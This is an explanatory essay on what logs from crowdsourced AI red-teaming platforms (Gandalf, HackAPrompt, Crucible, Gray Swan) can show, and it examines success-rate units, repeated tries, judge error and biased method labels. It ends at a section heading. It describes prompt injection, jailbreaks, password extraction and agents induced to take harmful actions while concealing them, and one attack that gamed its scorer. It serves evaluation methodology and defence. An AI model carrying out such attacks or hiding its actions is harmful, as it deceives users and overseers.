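# What crowdsourced red teaming platform data can and cannot show

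## What challenge platforms record and the claim under test

Crowdsourced red teaming means inviting the public to attack an AI system to find out where its safeguards fail. It usually happens on a challenge platform, a public website where volunteers try to make an AI system break a stated rule while the operator logs and scores every attempt. The targets are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or agents built on them, which can also read email, edit files or place orders. Several challenge platforms have run since 2023, and one has gathered more than 40 million messages.

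Security teams value the logs as a stock of real attacks. Researchers have also begun to use them as evidence in comparisons, such as whether one attack method works better than another. An attack method here means the way a player produces an attack, such as typing it by hand or running a script that generates hundreds of variants. Even when a log contains a few hundred thousand tries, the strength of its evidence for such a comparison depends on how those tries came to be in the log.

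Red teaming, in the broad sense used in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), is any probing of an AI system for undesirable behaviour. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection as overriding a system's original instructions with specially written input, and jailbreaking as using prompts to make a model do or say things it should not. Injection can also be indirect, where the attacker plants the text in an email or web page that the system reads while working for someone else.

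### One player's visit

Gandalf is a free browser game from the security company Lakera. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a language model is given a password and the player tries to extract it. Each level shows a short description that hints at the defence in place. The player types a message and receives either the model's reply or, if a filter has caught something, a stock refusal. Each message is one attempt. The player enters guesses at the password in a separate box, and a correct guess opens the next level. At some point the player either wins the level or closes the browser tab. A player may leave because the level is too hard or for a reason unrelated to the game, and the log looks the same in both cases because it only shows that the messages stopped.

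Other platforms add choices, money and more elaborate scoring. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, offered ten challenges and three models. Players experimented in an open "playground" and then uploaded a file of their best prompts, which the organisers ran again before scoring. The score rose with challenge difficulty, fell with prompt length, and doubled if the target was ChatGPT.

Crucible, run by the company Dreadnode, follows the capture-the-flag format of security contests, in which players prove they got in by finding a hidden string. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that players can type attempts into a chat window or send them from their own programs, for which Dreadnode supplies sample code.

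Gray Swan Arena runs timed contests with cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which players attacked agents whose makers' names were hidden. An automated judge ruled on each claimed success, and human experts heard appeals. A judge is any person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. On Gandalf, it is a simple password check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which players could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a ruling.

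| Platform | Dates | Participants | Attempts | Reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | May–June 2023 | over 2,800 | over 600,000 | $37,500 in prizes, leaderboard | Schulhoff and colleagues |
| Gandalf | since May 2023 | over 1 million | over 40 million, password guesses included | the next level | Pfister and colleagues |
| Crucible | 16 February 2024 to 21 March 2025 (period analysed) | 1,674 | 214,271 | a verified solve | Mulla and colleagues |
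| Gray Swan Arena, agent challenge | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | $171,800 in prizes | Zou and colleagues |
| Gray Swan Arena, indirect prompt injection | three weeks, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | $40,000 in prizes | Dziemian and colleagues |

The indirect prompt injection contest has since become a regular event. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, followed by a three-week public bug bounty.

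### What the log holds and what it lacks

A challenge platform's log has few core fields. For Crucible, Mulla and colleagues list timestamps, inputs, outputs and whether the attempt succeeded, all tied to a user. The HackAPrompt playground data contain 589,331 entries, each with the level, text, reply, model, length and outcome, but nothing to show which entries came from the same person. A thousand near-identical messages in that file could come from one persistent player or from a thousand beginners who had read the same blog post. The prompts that players uploaded for scoring are tied to a user, but they are final versions, and the failed attempts that led to them are in the anonymous file.

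No field records how good a player was on arrival. A professional penetration tester and a curious teenager each get a user number.

Work away from the keyboard also leaves no trace. Mulla and colleagues measure the time to a solution from a player's first attempt to the successful one, and they point out that this span can include offline thinking and planning. It can also include breaks, such as sleep. Tool use is just as hard to detect. Schulhoff and colleagues report that competitors wrote most HackAPrompt prompts by hand, but that some teams built software to share prompts among members, test them in bulk and partly automate shortening them. Teams could have up to four members, so a single leaderboard entry may reflect the work of four people using such software.

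Challenge logs also leave out people who never took part, such as skilled attackers who find these games childish or prefer to keep a working attack private. Any percentage computed from a log therefore describes only the participants.

These gaps are understandable, since the operators built the platforms to find weaknesses, and the logs serve that purpose well. Pfister and colleagues describe Gandalf as a system for identifying vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them maliciously, and Gray Swan (2025) gives much the same reason for its agent challenge. For that purpose, it is good for skilled people to concentrate on whichever targets they think they can break, using whatever works. But comparing methods requires similar people to try each method on similar targets, whether or not the method looks promising.

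The incentives affected which models players attacked. The HackAPrompt organisers expected players to favour GPT-3, which was the default model and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. Players instead sent 276,506 prompts to ChatGPT, 227,801 to a smaller model called FLAN-T5 and only 55,854 to GPT-3. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the double score for ChatGPT and a separate cash prize for FLAN-T5. The counts are therefore poor evidence of which model attackers would choose without those incentives.

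Some operators design their challenges to compare models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different random set of pseudonyms for the models, which also made the default model effectively random. This removes one reason for strong players to concentrate on a well-known model, but it does not help compare methods. Crucible comes closer to allowing a comparison of methods because players can use either a chat window or a program. Mulla and colleagues credit this design with making their comparison possible, although players chose for themselves which one to use.

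### Two results that point opposite ways

In April 2025, Mulla and colleagues published the best-known comparison of methods based on a platform log. Their unit of analysis was the player–challenge pair, which covers everything one player did on one challenge and counts as solved or unsolved. They inferred from the logs which pairs involved automation and found that players solved 69.5% of the automated pairs and 47.6% of the manual ones. They concluded that automation significantly outperforms manual technique, and that red teams should add systematic algorithmic testing to their creative work.

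Six months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported a result in *The Attacker Moves Second* that seems to show the opposite. They tried to break twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using several automated attacks and a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants typed attacks into a web page, watched the agent act on them, and scored more for shorter attacks. Of the 29 scenarios that both the entrants and an automated search attacked, the entrants as a group broke all of them and the search broke 69%. The researchers concluded that nobody can yet rely entirely on automated methods to expose vulnerabilities.

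The two figures for automation are almost identical, but this is an unhelpful coincidence because they measure different things. On Crucible, "automated" means that a person wrote or ran a script for at least part of the work. In the later study, it means that a program ran without human steering, with one language model proposing attacks, another grading them, and the better ones seeding the next round. The human sides also differ, with separate individuals in one case and a pooled crowd in the other. Choosing the larger dataset would not resolve the difference between the findings, because more rows reduce the random error in a percentage, and random error is not the cause of the difference.

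### What "better" would have to mean

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a hypothetical case in which a team tests a new jailbreaking method and gets an attack success rate of 65%, against 40% for an existing one. An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by some count of tries, and it means little unless the reader knows which count. The two rates describe what happened in the test, but calling the new method superior is a further claim about cases nobody tested and about what counts as superior. Chouldechova and colleagues call the number researchers compute the estimate and the quantity they want to know the estimand. They argue that comparisons of success rates often fail because nobody has specified the estimand.

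In their example, the same team runs both methods, but players on a challenge platform choose their own. Accounting for this self-selection requires some ideas from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would have happened under different conditions.

For one player on one challenge, Y(script) is the result if the player uses a script and Y(hand) is the result if the player works by hand, with 1 for solved and 0 for unsolved. These are the player's potential outcomes. The effect of the script is Y(script) − Y(hand). It is 1 if the player would solve the challenge only with the script, −1 if the player would solve it only by hand, and 0 if the method makes no difference. Only one of the two results ever happens. Asking the player to try again with the other method does little to help, because someone who has already solved a challenge cannot attempt it again without knowing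 the solution.

Researchers therefore look for an average effect over a group. What a log offers directly is something else, the success of those who chose scripts minus the success of those who chose to type. That gap has two parts:

observed gap = (script users with scripts − script users had they typed) + (script users had they typed − typists typing)

The first bracket is the effect of scripts on the people who used them. The second is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had typed, whether because the people differ or because they took on different challenges.

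The observed gap in the Crucible data is about 22 percentage points. How much scripts added depends on what share of their challenges script users would have solved by hand, which the log does not record. If, for illustration, they would have solved 60%, then scripts added 9.5 points and the other 12.4 would have existed without them. If they would have solved 69.5%, the same rate they achieved with scripts, then scripts added nothing. If they would have solved only 40%, because they saved their scripts for the hardest challenges, then scripts added 29.5 points and the published gap understates their value.

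### Running shoes

The same argument has arisen in marathon running. In 2017 Nike released the Vaporfly, promoting it as a shoe built for record-breaking speed. *Wired* magazine looked at amateurs in the New York City Marathon and found that those wearing the shoe ran the second half of the race faster, on average, than other runners. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) gives that analysis little scientific weight because it relied on data that runners self-reported on the fitness app Strava.

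Even honest reporting would not have shown whether the shoe made runners faster. Runners who buy a new racing shoe are probably keen, and keen runners train more and pace themselves better. Training is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both which shoe a runner wears and how fast they run. A fair comparison needs exchangeability, which means that the two groups would have run equally fast if they had all worn the same shoe.

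Guinness, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Study of the Effect of Nike Vaporfly Shoes*, tried to estimate the shoes' effect from the marathon results of elite and sub-elite athletes from 2015 to 2019. They identified the shoes from photographs and controlled for the athlete's ability and the race's difficulty. Assuming that the shoe takes the same number of minutes off everyone's time, they estimated that it saved men 2.0 to 3.9 minutes and women 0.8 to 3.5, compared with whatever they wore before switching.

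Such an adjustment also needs overlap, with comparable runners wearing both kinds of shoe on comparable courses. If every fast runner had switched to the new shoes on the day of release and no slow runner ever had, there would be no fast runners in old shoes to compare with, and no formula could correct for that.

In the marathon analogy, the shoe corresponds to the attack method, the runner's ability to the user's skill, and the course to the challenge. Skill is harder to measure on platforms because the median Crucible user attempted two challenges, while a serious marathon runner has a record of earlier races.

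### The inference, premise by premise

The step from "method A has the higher success rate" to "method A is the better method" rests on five premises.

1. Both rates count the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that no competent medical study would set three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. Success per message and success per person are no more alike than that, even when they come from one log.

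2. The researchers have sorted the attempts correctly by method, and the sorting does not itself depend on effort, meaning the number of attempts and the time a player puts in. If a long run of attempts earns the label "automated" partly by being long, the label brings persistence with it, and persistent players may solve more whatever tools they use.

3. Both methods faced the same targets. On Crucible the share of players who solved a challenge ran from 4% to 95%, so a method could look excellent or hopeless depending on where its users spent their time.

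4. The users of the two methods were alike in skill and persistence. This is exchangeability applied to people. Skill is the simpler half. Persistence is awkward, because a stubborn player may be more inclined to write a script, while a script also makes it cheap to go on. Part of any difference in persistence could therefore belong to the method's own effect.

5. What holds for these players holds for the attackers of concern. Volunteers attack under a platform's rules and for a platform's rewards. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues report, they could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to trigger, and the authors themselves call this more permissive than typical real-world conditions.

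The first four premises together would support a claim about these players on these challenges. Extending the claim beyond them also requires the fifth. If any premise is false, the gap in rates is no longer good evidence that A is the better method, although A could still be better. How much the evidence weakens depends on the size of the failure and the direction in which it shifts the gap.

The two headline results have different weaknesses. Mulla and colleagues count the same unit on both sides, which is a strength, but their comparison depends on an inferred label and on players' own choice of challenge and method. Nasr and colleagues gave the crowd and the search the same 29 scenarios, so the targets were equal. Their comparison is weaker in what it counts and in who is attacking, which they acknowledge. They write that entrants in open competitions range from experts to near-beginners,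 and that some may simply spam the submission box, possibly with a script. An attempt also takes far more effort for a person than for a program. Finally, people spread their effort unevenly over the scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues would have trusted the comparison more if every participant had made the same number of attempts on each.

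## What a success rate counts

The first premise is that both rates in a comparison count the same thing. This can fail even within one log, because researchers can calculate success per attempt, per player–challenge pair, per player or per challenge. In the Crucible data of Mulla and colleagues, 4,214 of 214,271 attempts succeeded (1.97%). Players solved 48.79% of player–challenge pairs, a much higher rate because someone who fails thirty times and then succeeds counts as one solved pair. Of the 1,674 players, 58.9% solved at least one challenge. At least seven people solved each of the 30 challenges, so 100% of challenges were solved.

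| Log | Unit counted | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible | attempts | 4,214 | 214,271 | 1.97% |
| Crucible | player–challenge pairs | 3,233 | 6,627 | 48.8% |
| Crucible | players who solved anything | about 986 | 1,674 | 58.9% |
| Crucible | challenges that somebody solved | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Indirect prompt injection contest | chats | 8,648 | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection contest | submissions | 8,648 | 67,634 | 12.8% |

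Which total to divide successes by depends on what happens to attackers when an attempt fails. If a service suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages, the success rate per message matters most. If attackers can keep trying without penalty, the share who eventually get in is closer to the real risk. A developer who only wants to know whether anyone can break a defence needs the share of challenges that were solved at least once.

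The rate per attempt also gives more weight to people who make more attempts. One Crucible player made 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the log. That player counts as much in the rate per attempt as about 2,000 players who each made the median 18, but only once in the rate per person. Challenges with more attempts also get more weight. The hardest one attracted 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded. Without it, the rate per attempt would rise by a third, to about 2.6%, while the rate per pair would rise only from 48.8% to 51.0%.

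Which method looks better can depend on the total used to calculate the success rate. Mulla and colleagues describe an automated session that extracted a secret on its 614th attempt, and a manual session on another challenge that did so on its 12th. Each adds one to the count of solved pairs, but per attempt, the automated session succeeded 0.16% of the time and the manual session 8.3%.

The last two rows of the table come from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, where a chat is any attack that a player tried and a submission is one that the player sent to the judges. The rate per submission is higher largely because players could hold back attacks that had visibly failed, so it partly reflects how well they predicted the judges' rulings. The published rate per chat counts every attack that players held back as a failure, even though the judges never ruled on those attacks. The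 organisers also removed exact repeats of a text against the same model and scenario, but repeats that differed by only a comma still count as separate chats.

Counting scenarios instead of chats also changes the success rate. Contestants broke the most resistant model in only 0.5% of chats, but in 13 of 37 scenarios.

### Many tries at one target

Most of these differences come from repetition. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All K tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

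probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per try (p) | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

Players on Crucible made an average of 32 attempts at each challenge they tried. With p at 1.97%, the formula gives 47%, very near the 48.8% that players achieved. The match is mostly luck, because real players stop when they win, learn from the replies they get, and differ enormously in how long they persist. The success rate per attempt also varied by challenge, from 0.03% on the hardest to 28% on the easiest.

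When the chance of success on a single try varies between targets, the average chance doesn't determine how often repeated tries will succeed. Suppose a single try works 20% of the time on average across a set of harmful requests. If a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, 49 tries at each request will still succeed on only 20% of them. But if every request has a 20% chance on each try, 49 tries will succeed on practically all of them. Two methods with the same success rate on a single try can therefore have very different rates after many tries, and a method that is worse on a single try can overtake a better one.

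### The best of 392 against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to estimate) are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each computed rate is a sound estimate of its own estimand. They ask researchers to define each estimand by specifying what counts as success, what range of harmful goals the attacks pursue, and under what conditions the attacker works. They also note that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of goals an attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A researcher can raise it by allowing more tries at each goal.

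Their main example is a paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared a new automated jailbreaking method with an established one on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model. The new method scored 0.89 and the old one 0.31. The new method sends the same request under 49 settings that control the model's word choice and draws eight responses under each. A scoring program then selects the most promising of the 392 responses, and the judge evaluates only that one. For the older method, the researchers refined a string of text over 500 steps, attached it to the request, and drew a single response.

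The 0.89 is therefore close to the chance that at least one of 392 responses is a success, while the 0.31 is the chance that a single response is a success. A request with even a 1% chance of working each time will work at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older method 392 chances too, by trying 392 of the strings it produced along the way. Without such a test, the two published numbers do not show which method is better, though the new one may be.

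They also reran the new method's experiment to see where its advantage came from, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each setting. The success rate on a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working on each try, which added up to a large chance over 49 tries. Other requests became less likely to work, which kept the average on a single response flat.

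Chouldechova and colleagues asked how much of the success of sophisticated attacks comes from repetition. An earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues had allowed 17 jailbreaking methods about 50 tries per request and compared them with a baseline that sent each request once in its original wording. On one Llama 2 model, the baseline scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature and reached 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, there is little reason to call a method an advance if it does not clearly outperform repeating the original request, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that new methods be required to pass that test.

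The same problem applies within player–challenge pairs. In Crucible's comparison of automated and manual pairs, players chose K themselves, and automated sessions ran to far more attempts than manual ones. Whether this undermines the comparison depends on what it is meant to estimate. A red team deciding whether to give its members scripts would want to include the extra attempts, since making attempts quick and easy is much of a script's purpose. A researcher asking whether scripts produce better attacks has to compare equal numbers of attempts.

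With a log of every attempt, researchers can begin to answer either question. For instance, they could report the share of players who had solved a challenge by their 10th, 50th and 200th attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that incoherent comparisons are often impossible to repair afterwards unless the original experimenters logged their data in great detail, which challenge platforms usually do.

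### One search against a crowd

Repetition also affects the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, in which people broke all 29 scenarios and an automated search broke 20 (69%). Each scenario gives a language model, usually one with a defence, a task from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests indirect prompt injection in simulated office and travel work. The search ran once on each scenario, with up to 800 queries to the target. A scenario counted as broken by people if any participant broke it, and usually somewhat fewer than 500 people tried.

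Suppose 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of succeeding at some scenario. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A program with the same 1% chance and a single run would fail 99% of the time. The crowd could therefore get its perfect score even if the typical participant were far worse than the search.

Differences in skill make the crowd even more likely to succeed. If five of the 500 people are certain to succeed and the other 495 have no chance, the average success rate is still 1%, but the crowd always succeeds. Copying reduces this advantage, because 500 people who all try the same trick from the same forum are closer to one attacker than to 500. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, writing that results varied a lot between runs of the search and that it would probably benefit from several independent runs.

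They also compared the search with individuals, which is fairer. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, six percentage points more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. That lead is about two scenarios, and it comes from the best of three people who were keen enough to attempt everything. On this evidence, one dedicated person and one run of the search do roughly equally well.

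The rule for success also differed, this time to the humans' disadvantage. In the contest, an attack passed only if the agent carried out the attacker's task and also finished the user's original one. The automated attacks had to achieve only the first. For their main results, Nasr and colleagues recounted the human attacks under the looser rule, but people had been trying to meet the stricter one when they wrote them. Some may have dropped an approach that hijacked the agent but ruined the user's task, and the scoring gave all of them a reason to keep their attacks short.

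In one of the contest's scenarios, 9.3% of submissions against the model Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when it had no defence, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter was screening for attacks. A filter that only blocks things should not help attackers, so players probably behaved differently in the two challenges. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave players who had found a working attack good reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Each version that worked counted as another success. Players may also have reused a working attack from one challenge in the other.

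Nasr and colleagues' narrower conclusion about relying on automation still holds. In nine scenarios, people found working attacks that the automated search missed, and a developer who had used only that one run would not have known about them. This is good evidence for using a crowd as well as a program, though it is weak evidence that people are better attackers.

### GPT-Red

A comparison in July 2026 had the opposite result. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that an automated attacker of the same name succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for humans. The scenarios came from an internal copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had run. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains that the system learned by self-play. It earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting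 them and finishing their tasks, so each side faced an improving opponent.

It is hard to tell what the 13% measures. The announcement describes it as the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded, while the paper describes the same comparison as an average attack success rate. Elsewhere, the paper uses "success rate" in one test for the share of cases in which at least one attack works, and in another for the average across attempts.

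In the original contest, at least one participant broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios. If the human figure counted a scenario as broken whenever anyone broke it, as Nasr and colleagues did, it should be well above 13%. It looks more like an average over individual human attacks, although the internal copy may have differed from the original contest in ways that lowered the figure. If it is an average, one study pooled its human results and the other averaged them, and each method favoured the side that did better in that study.

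GPT-Red's 84% also depends on rehearsal, because it can try an attack on the target, study the result and revise before submitting a final version. Its rehearsal tool can show it the target's full run, the probabilities the target assigned to its words, and feedback from judge models. Human contestants could rehearse too, but they saw only the target's response. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which has no special training in attack, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without rehearsal. It did much better with access to the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of the gap between the humans' 13% and GPT-Red's 84% therefore comes from rehearsal with good feedback, and part from training.

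GPT-Red's score of 84% would still be a large lead over a pooled human figure of 35% or 40%. But Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find kinds of attack that it does not produce.

The paper's comparisons between machines are easier to interpret because they hold the number of attempts equal. In one, the same attacking model made either N separate attempts or N attempts in sequence, seeing the result of each before making the next. In both cases, success meant at least one working attack. Wallace and colleagues plotted the success rate against N and found that sequential attempts did better, by a margin that grew with N. The number of attempts was the same, so the gap can be attributed to working in sequence. A similar plot for a crowd of people, showing success rate against total attempts, would make the human comparisons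 much more informative.

### When the judge is wrong

Two rates with the same unit and number of tries can still mislead, because a person or program has to decide which attempts succeeded. Sometimes the goals are badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test whether models assist forbidden political activity. Complying would clearly have broken the relevant policy in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were harmless, often because they only asked whether the model was able to do something. Challenge platforms mostly avoid this problem by setting a concrete goal, such as getting the model to reveal a password.

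Where the goal is sound, the judge can still make mistakes of two kinds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it also marks as successes. If α is the true probability that an attack succeeds, then:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems (α = 0.5), and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second. The expected measured success rates are therefore 0.60 and 0.46. On the first system, the judge more often mistakes failed attacks for successes, while on the second it more often mistakes successful attacks for failures. A reader comparing the two rates would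 wrongly conclude that the first system is less safe.

Judge errors can also distort comparisons between attack methods. Suppose that typed and automated attacks both succeed 10% of the time, and that the judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes from each. If it also counts 2% of failed typed attacks and 12% of failed automated ones as successes, the expected measured success rates are 10.8% and 19.8%, so automation would look nearly twice as effective despite the equal true rates.

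There are reasons to expect uneven errors of this kind. Some automated attacks add strings of characters that are not words, which may push a model into confused or invented answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that common judges mistake some invented answers for harmful ones. They also describe an attack that its developers scored with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both Anthropic models. With a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

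Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring. One attack that Nasr and colleagues trained raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repetition, but this revealed little about the defence. They guarded against this by checking the attacks by hand. In their human contest, entrants could appeal to human judges when the automatic check failed. Appeals recover real successes that the check missed, but nobody has a reason to appeal against an undeserved success, so the process can only raise the human rate.

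A judge with the same error rates for every method can still produce a false gap between methods if one makes more tries. If nobody can break a target and the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed tries as successes, then by the formula for K tries, a player who makes 10 tries has a 9.6% chance of at least one false success, while a script that makes 500 has a 99.3% chance.

False positives distort a success rate most when real successes are rare, as they usually are in challenge logs. If the true success rate α is 1%, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.02, the expected recorded rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false positives. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the contest against GPT-5.6, a newer model, the grader recorded one success, which a person inspected and found to be a grading error.

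The definition of success matters as much as the judge's accuracy. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues required the agent to take the harmful action and not mention it in its reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10. The organisers kept the pass mark of 7 from earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. The model with the highest success rate for attackers took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those replies passed the concealment check. Counting the action alone would have given a rate nearly twice as high for the same attacks.

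If researchers know the error rates, they can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems in the example, this turns 0.60 and 0.46 back into 0.5 and 0.5. It requires people to grade a sample of attempts by hand for each method, because a single accuracy figure would hide how the judge's accuracy differs between methods. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and each method, and say that jailbreaking studies rarely report it even by target system.

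Crucible needs this correction less than most. Players prove a solve by producing a cryptographically signed token, so a judge has little chance of mistaking a failure for a success. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between automated and manual pairs, but the two sides had very different numbers of tries.

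## How attempts are sorted by method, and how effort enters the label

Players on Crucible never stated whether they were typing prompts by hand or running a script. Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the log, and one of their main clues was how many attempts a player made. The large difference in attempts between the two groups therefore partly results from the sorting, but the second premise requires that the sorting not depend on effort.

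### How Crucible's sessions got their labels

The researchers first split the log into sessions, each a run of attempts by one player on one challenge with no pause longer than five minutes. They dropped sessions shorter than a second as technical artefacts. Sessions with only one message have no duration, so if the researchers applied this rule literally, they also dropped all of those.

The researchers first labeled sessions using simple rules. A session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within any 60 seconds, and as manual if it had ten attempts or fewer. The rules covered 7,603 of the 19,823 sessions. The researchers also reviewed 159 sessions themselves to create a reference set.

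They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to classify less obvious sessions. It used the number of attempts, the variety of internet addresses, the regularity of the timing and the share of repeated messages. The number of attempts mattered most, with an importance score of 9,875, against 6,106 for addresses and 4,640 for timing. This is to be expected, since all three rules behind its training examples count attempts.

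Sessions that the classifier scored above a threshold went to two language model judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which used the messages as well as the statistics. The final count was 868 automated sessions, 18,944 manual ones, and 11 that mixed the two.

The reported total of 868 automated sessions does not match the judges' own counts. Claude flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881. Mulla and colleagues write that a session counted as automated if any judge flagged it, which would give at least 881. They also call this a majority rule, but a majority of two judges is both of them, which would give at most 580. Neither rule gives 868, so some further step must have changed the labels. The judges also disagreed on at least 301 sessions, a large number relative to the total of 868.

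The choice of interface was in principle a more direct clue to a player's method, but Mulla and colleagues do not list it among their features. A player who used Crucible's programming interface instead of its chat window was probably running code, though a programmer can also send handwritten messages one at a time through code.

The paper acknowledges that its procedure probably labels some manual sessions as automated. If those errors were unrelated to success, the published gap between automated and manual success rates would be too small. Suppose a third of the pairs labeled automated were really manual, and players solved them at the manual rate of 47.6%. The truly automated pairs would then need a success rate of about 80% to produce the published 69.5%.

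Errors that depend on persistence are a bigger problem, and the paper's check on its labels would not reveal them. Mulla and colleagues argue that consistent performance differences between the two groups help validate the sorting. But consistent differences could also appear if the label merely identified persistent players, whether or not they used scripts.

### Pairs that used both methods

The published comparison is between player–challenge pairs, some of which included both manual and automated sessions. The researchers counted a pair as automated if it had at least one automated session. Of the 347 automated pairs, 160 were purely automated and 187 were hybrids, so in most "automated" pairs the player also did some of the work by hand. Players solved the challenge in 76.9% of the purely automated pairs and 63.1% of the hybrids.

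If a player's script fails and the player later finds the secret by typing, the pair counts as a success for automation. The paper does not give the number of such cases, but players solved about 123 purely automated pairs and 118 hybrids. Scripts therefore solved between 35% of the 347 pairs, if typing produced every hybrid solution, and the published 69.5%, if scripts produced them all.

The lower success rate for hybrids is poor evidence that human involvement hurts, because failure itself tends to move pairs from the purely automated group into the hybrid one. If a player's script works in the first session, the player has no reason to open another, and the pair stays purely automated. If the script fails, the player may return several times, and any of those sessions could look manual. The label can also depend on the length of a pause, since typing followed by a script within five minutes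 counts as one session, while the same work with a six-minute pause counts as two.

Mulla and colleagues' advice to combine the two methods may well be good, but these rates do not help to settle it.

### Immortal time

Three players might start the same challenge by typing their attempts. One gives up after three tries and is labeled a manual failure. Another solves it on the third try and is labeled a manual success. The last fails ten times and then writes a script, so the whole case is labeled automated, including the ten typed failures. To get that label, the player had to neither solve the challenge nor quit before writing the script.

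Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion immortal time bias. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) defines immortal time as a stretch of follow-up in which the outcome could not occur, because of how the researchers defined treatment. The bias grows in proportion to the length of that stretch.

Statisticians first noticed this problem in studies of heart transplants. In the years after the first operation in 1967, doctors at Baylor University and at Stanford reported that transplants extended life. Brown, Hollander and Korwar (1973), in *Nonparametric Tests of Independence for Censored Data*, recount how the statistician Mitchell Gail objected that the doctors had compared transplant patients with candidates who died before a donor heart became available. One candidate in the Stanford records died on the day of acceptance into the programme and was therefore counted in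 the group without a transplant. Another waited 82 days for a heart and had to survive all 82 to join the transplant group.

Later analysts took Gail's criticism into account and found that survival after a transplant was consistent with survival among all candidates before one, and that there was too little long-term data to tell whether the operation extended life.

*The influence of immortal time bias in observational studies* (Zheng, Otahal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the bias with 1,000 simulated patients who have a scarring lung disease. Of these, 483 start taking a drug one year after joining the study. If analysts count that first year as treated time, the treated group has 278 deaths in 1,855 person-years, or 15.0 per 100, compared with 25.7 per 100 in the untreated group. But the patients were not yet taking the drug that year. Moving those 483 person-years to the untreated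 group changes the rates to 20.3 for treated patients and 19.5 for untreated, so the apparent benefit disappears even though no patient's survival time has changed.

A rule such as "more than 1,000 attempts" resembles one used in research on hormone therapy. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* discusses a study in which women who had used hormones for more than ten years had 45% lower mortality than non-users. Women had to survive those ten years to be counted as long-term users, while a non-user could die soon after joining the study. Similarly, a session can meet the attempts rule only if the player keeps going past 1,000 attempts.

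### Why the bias can go either way

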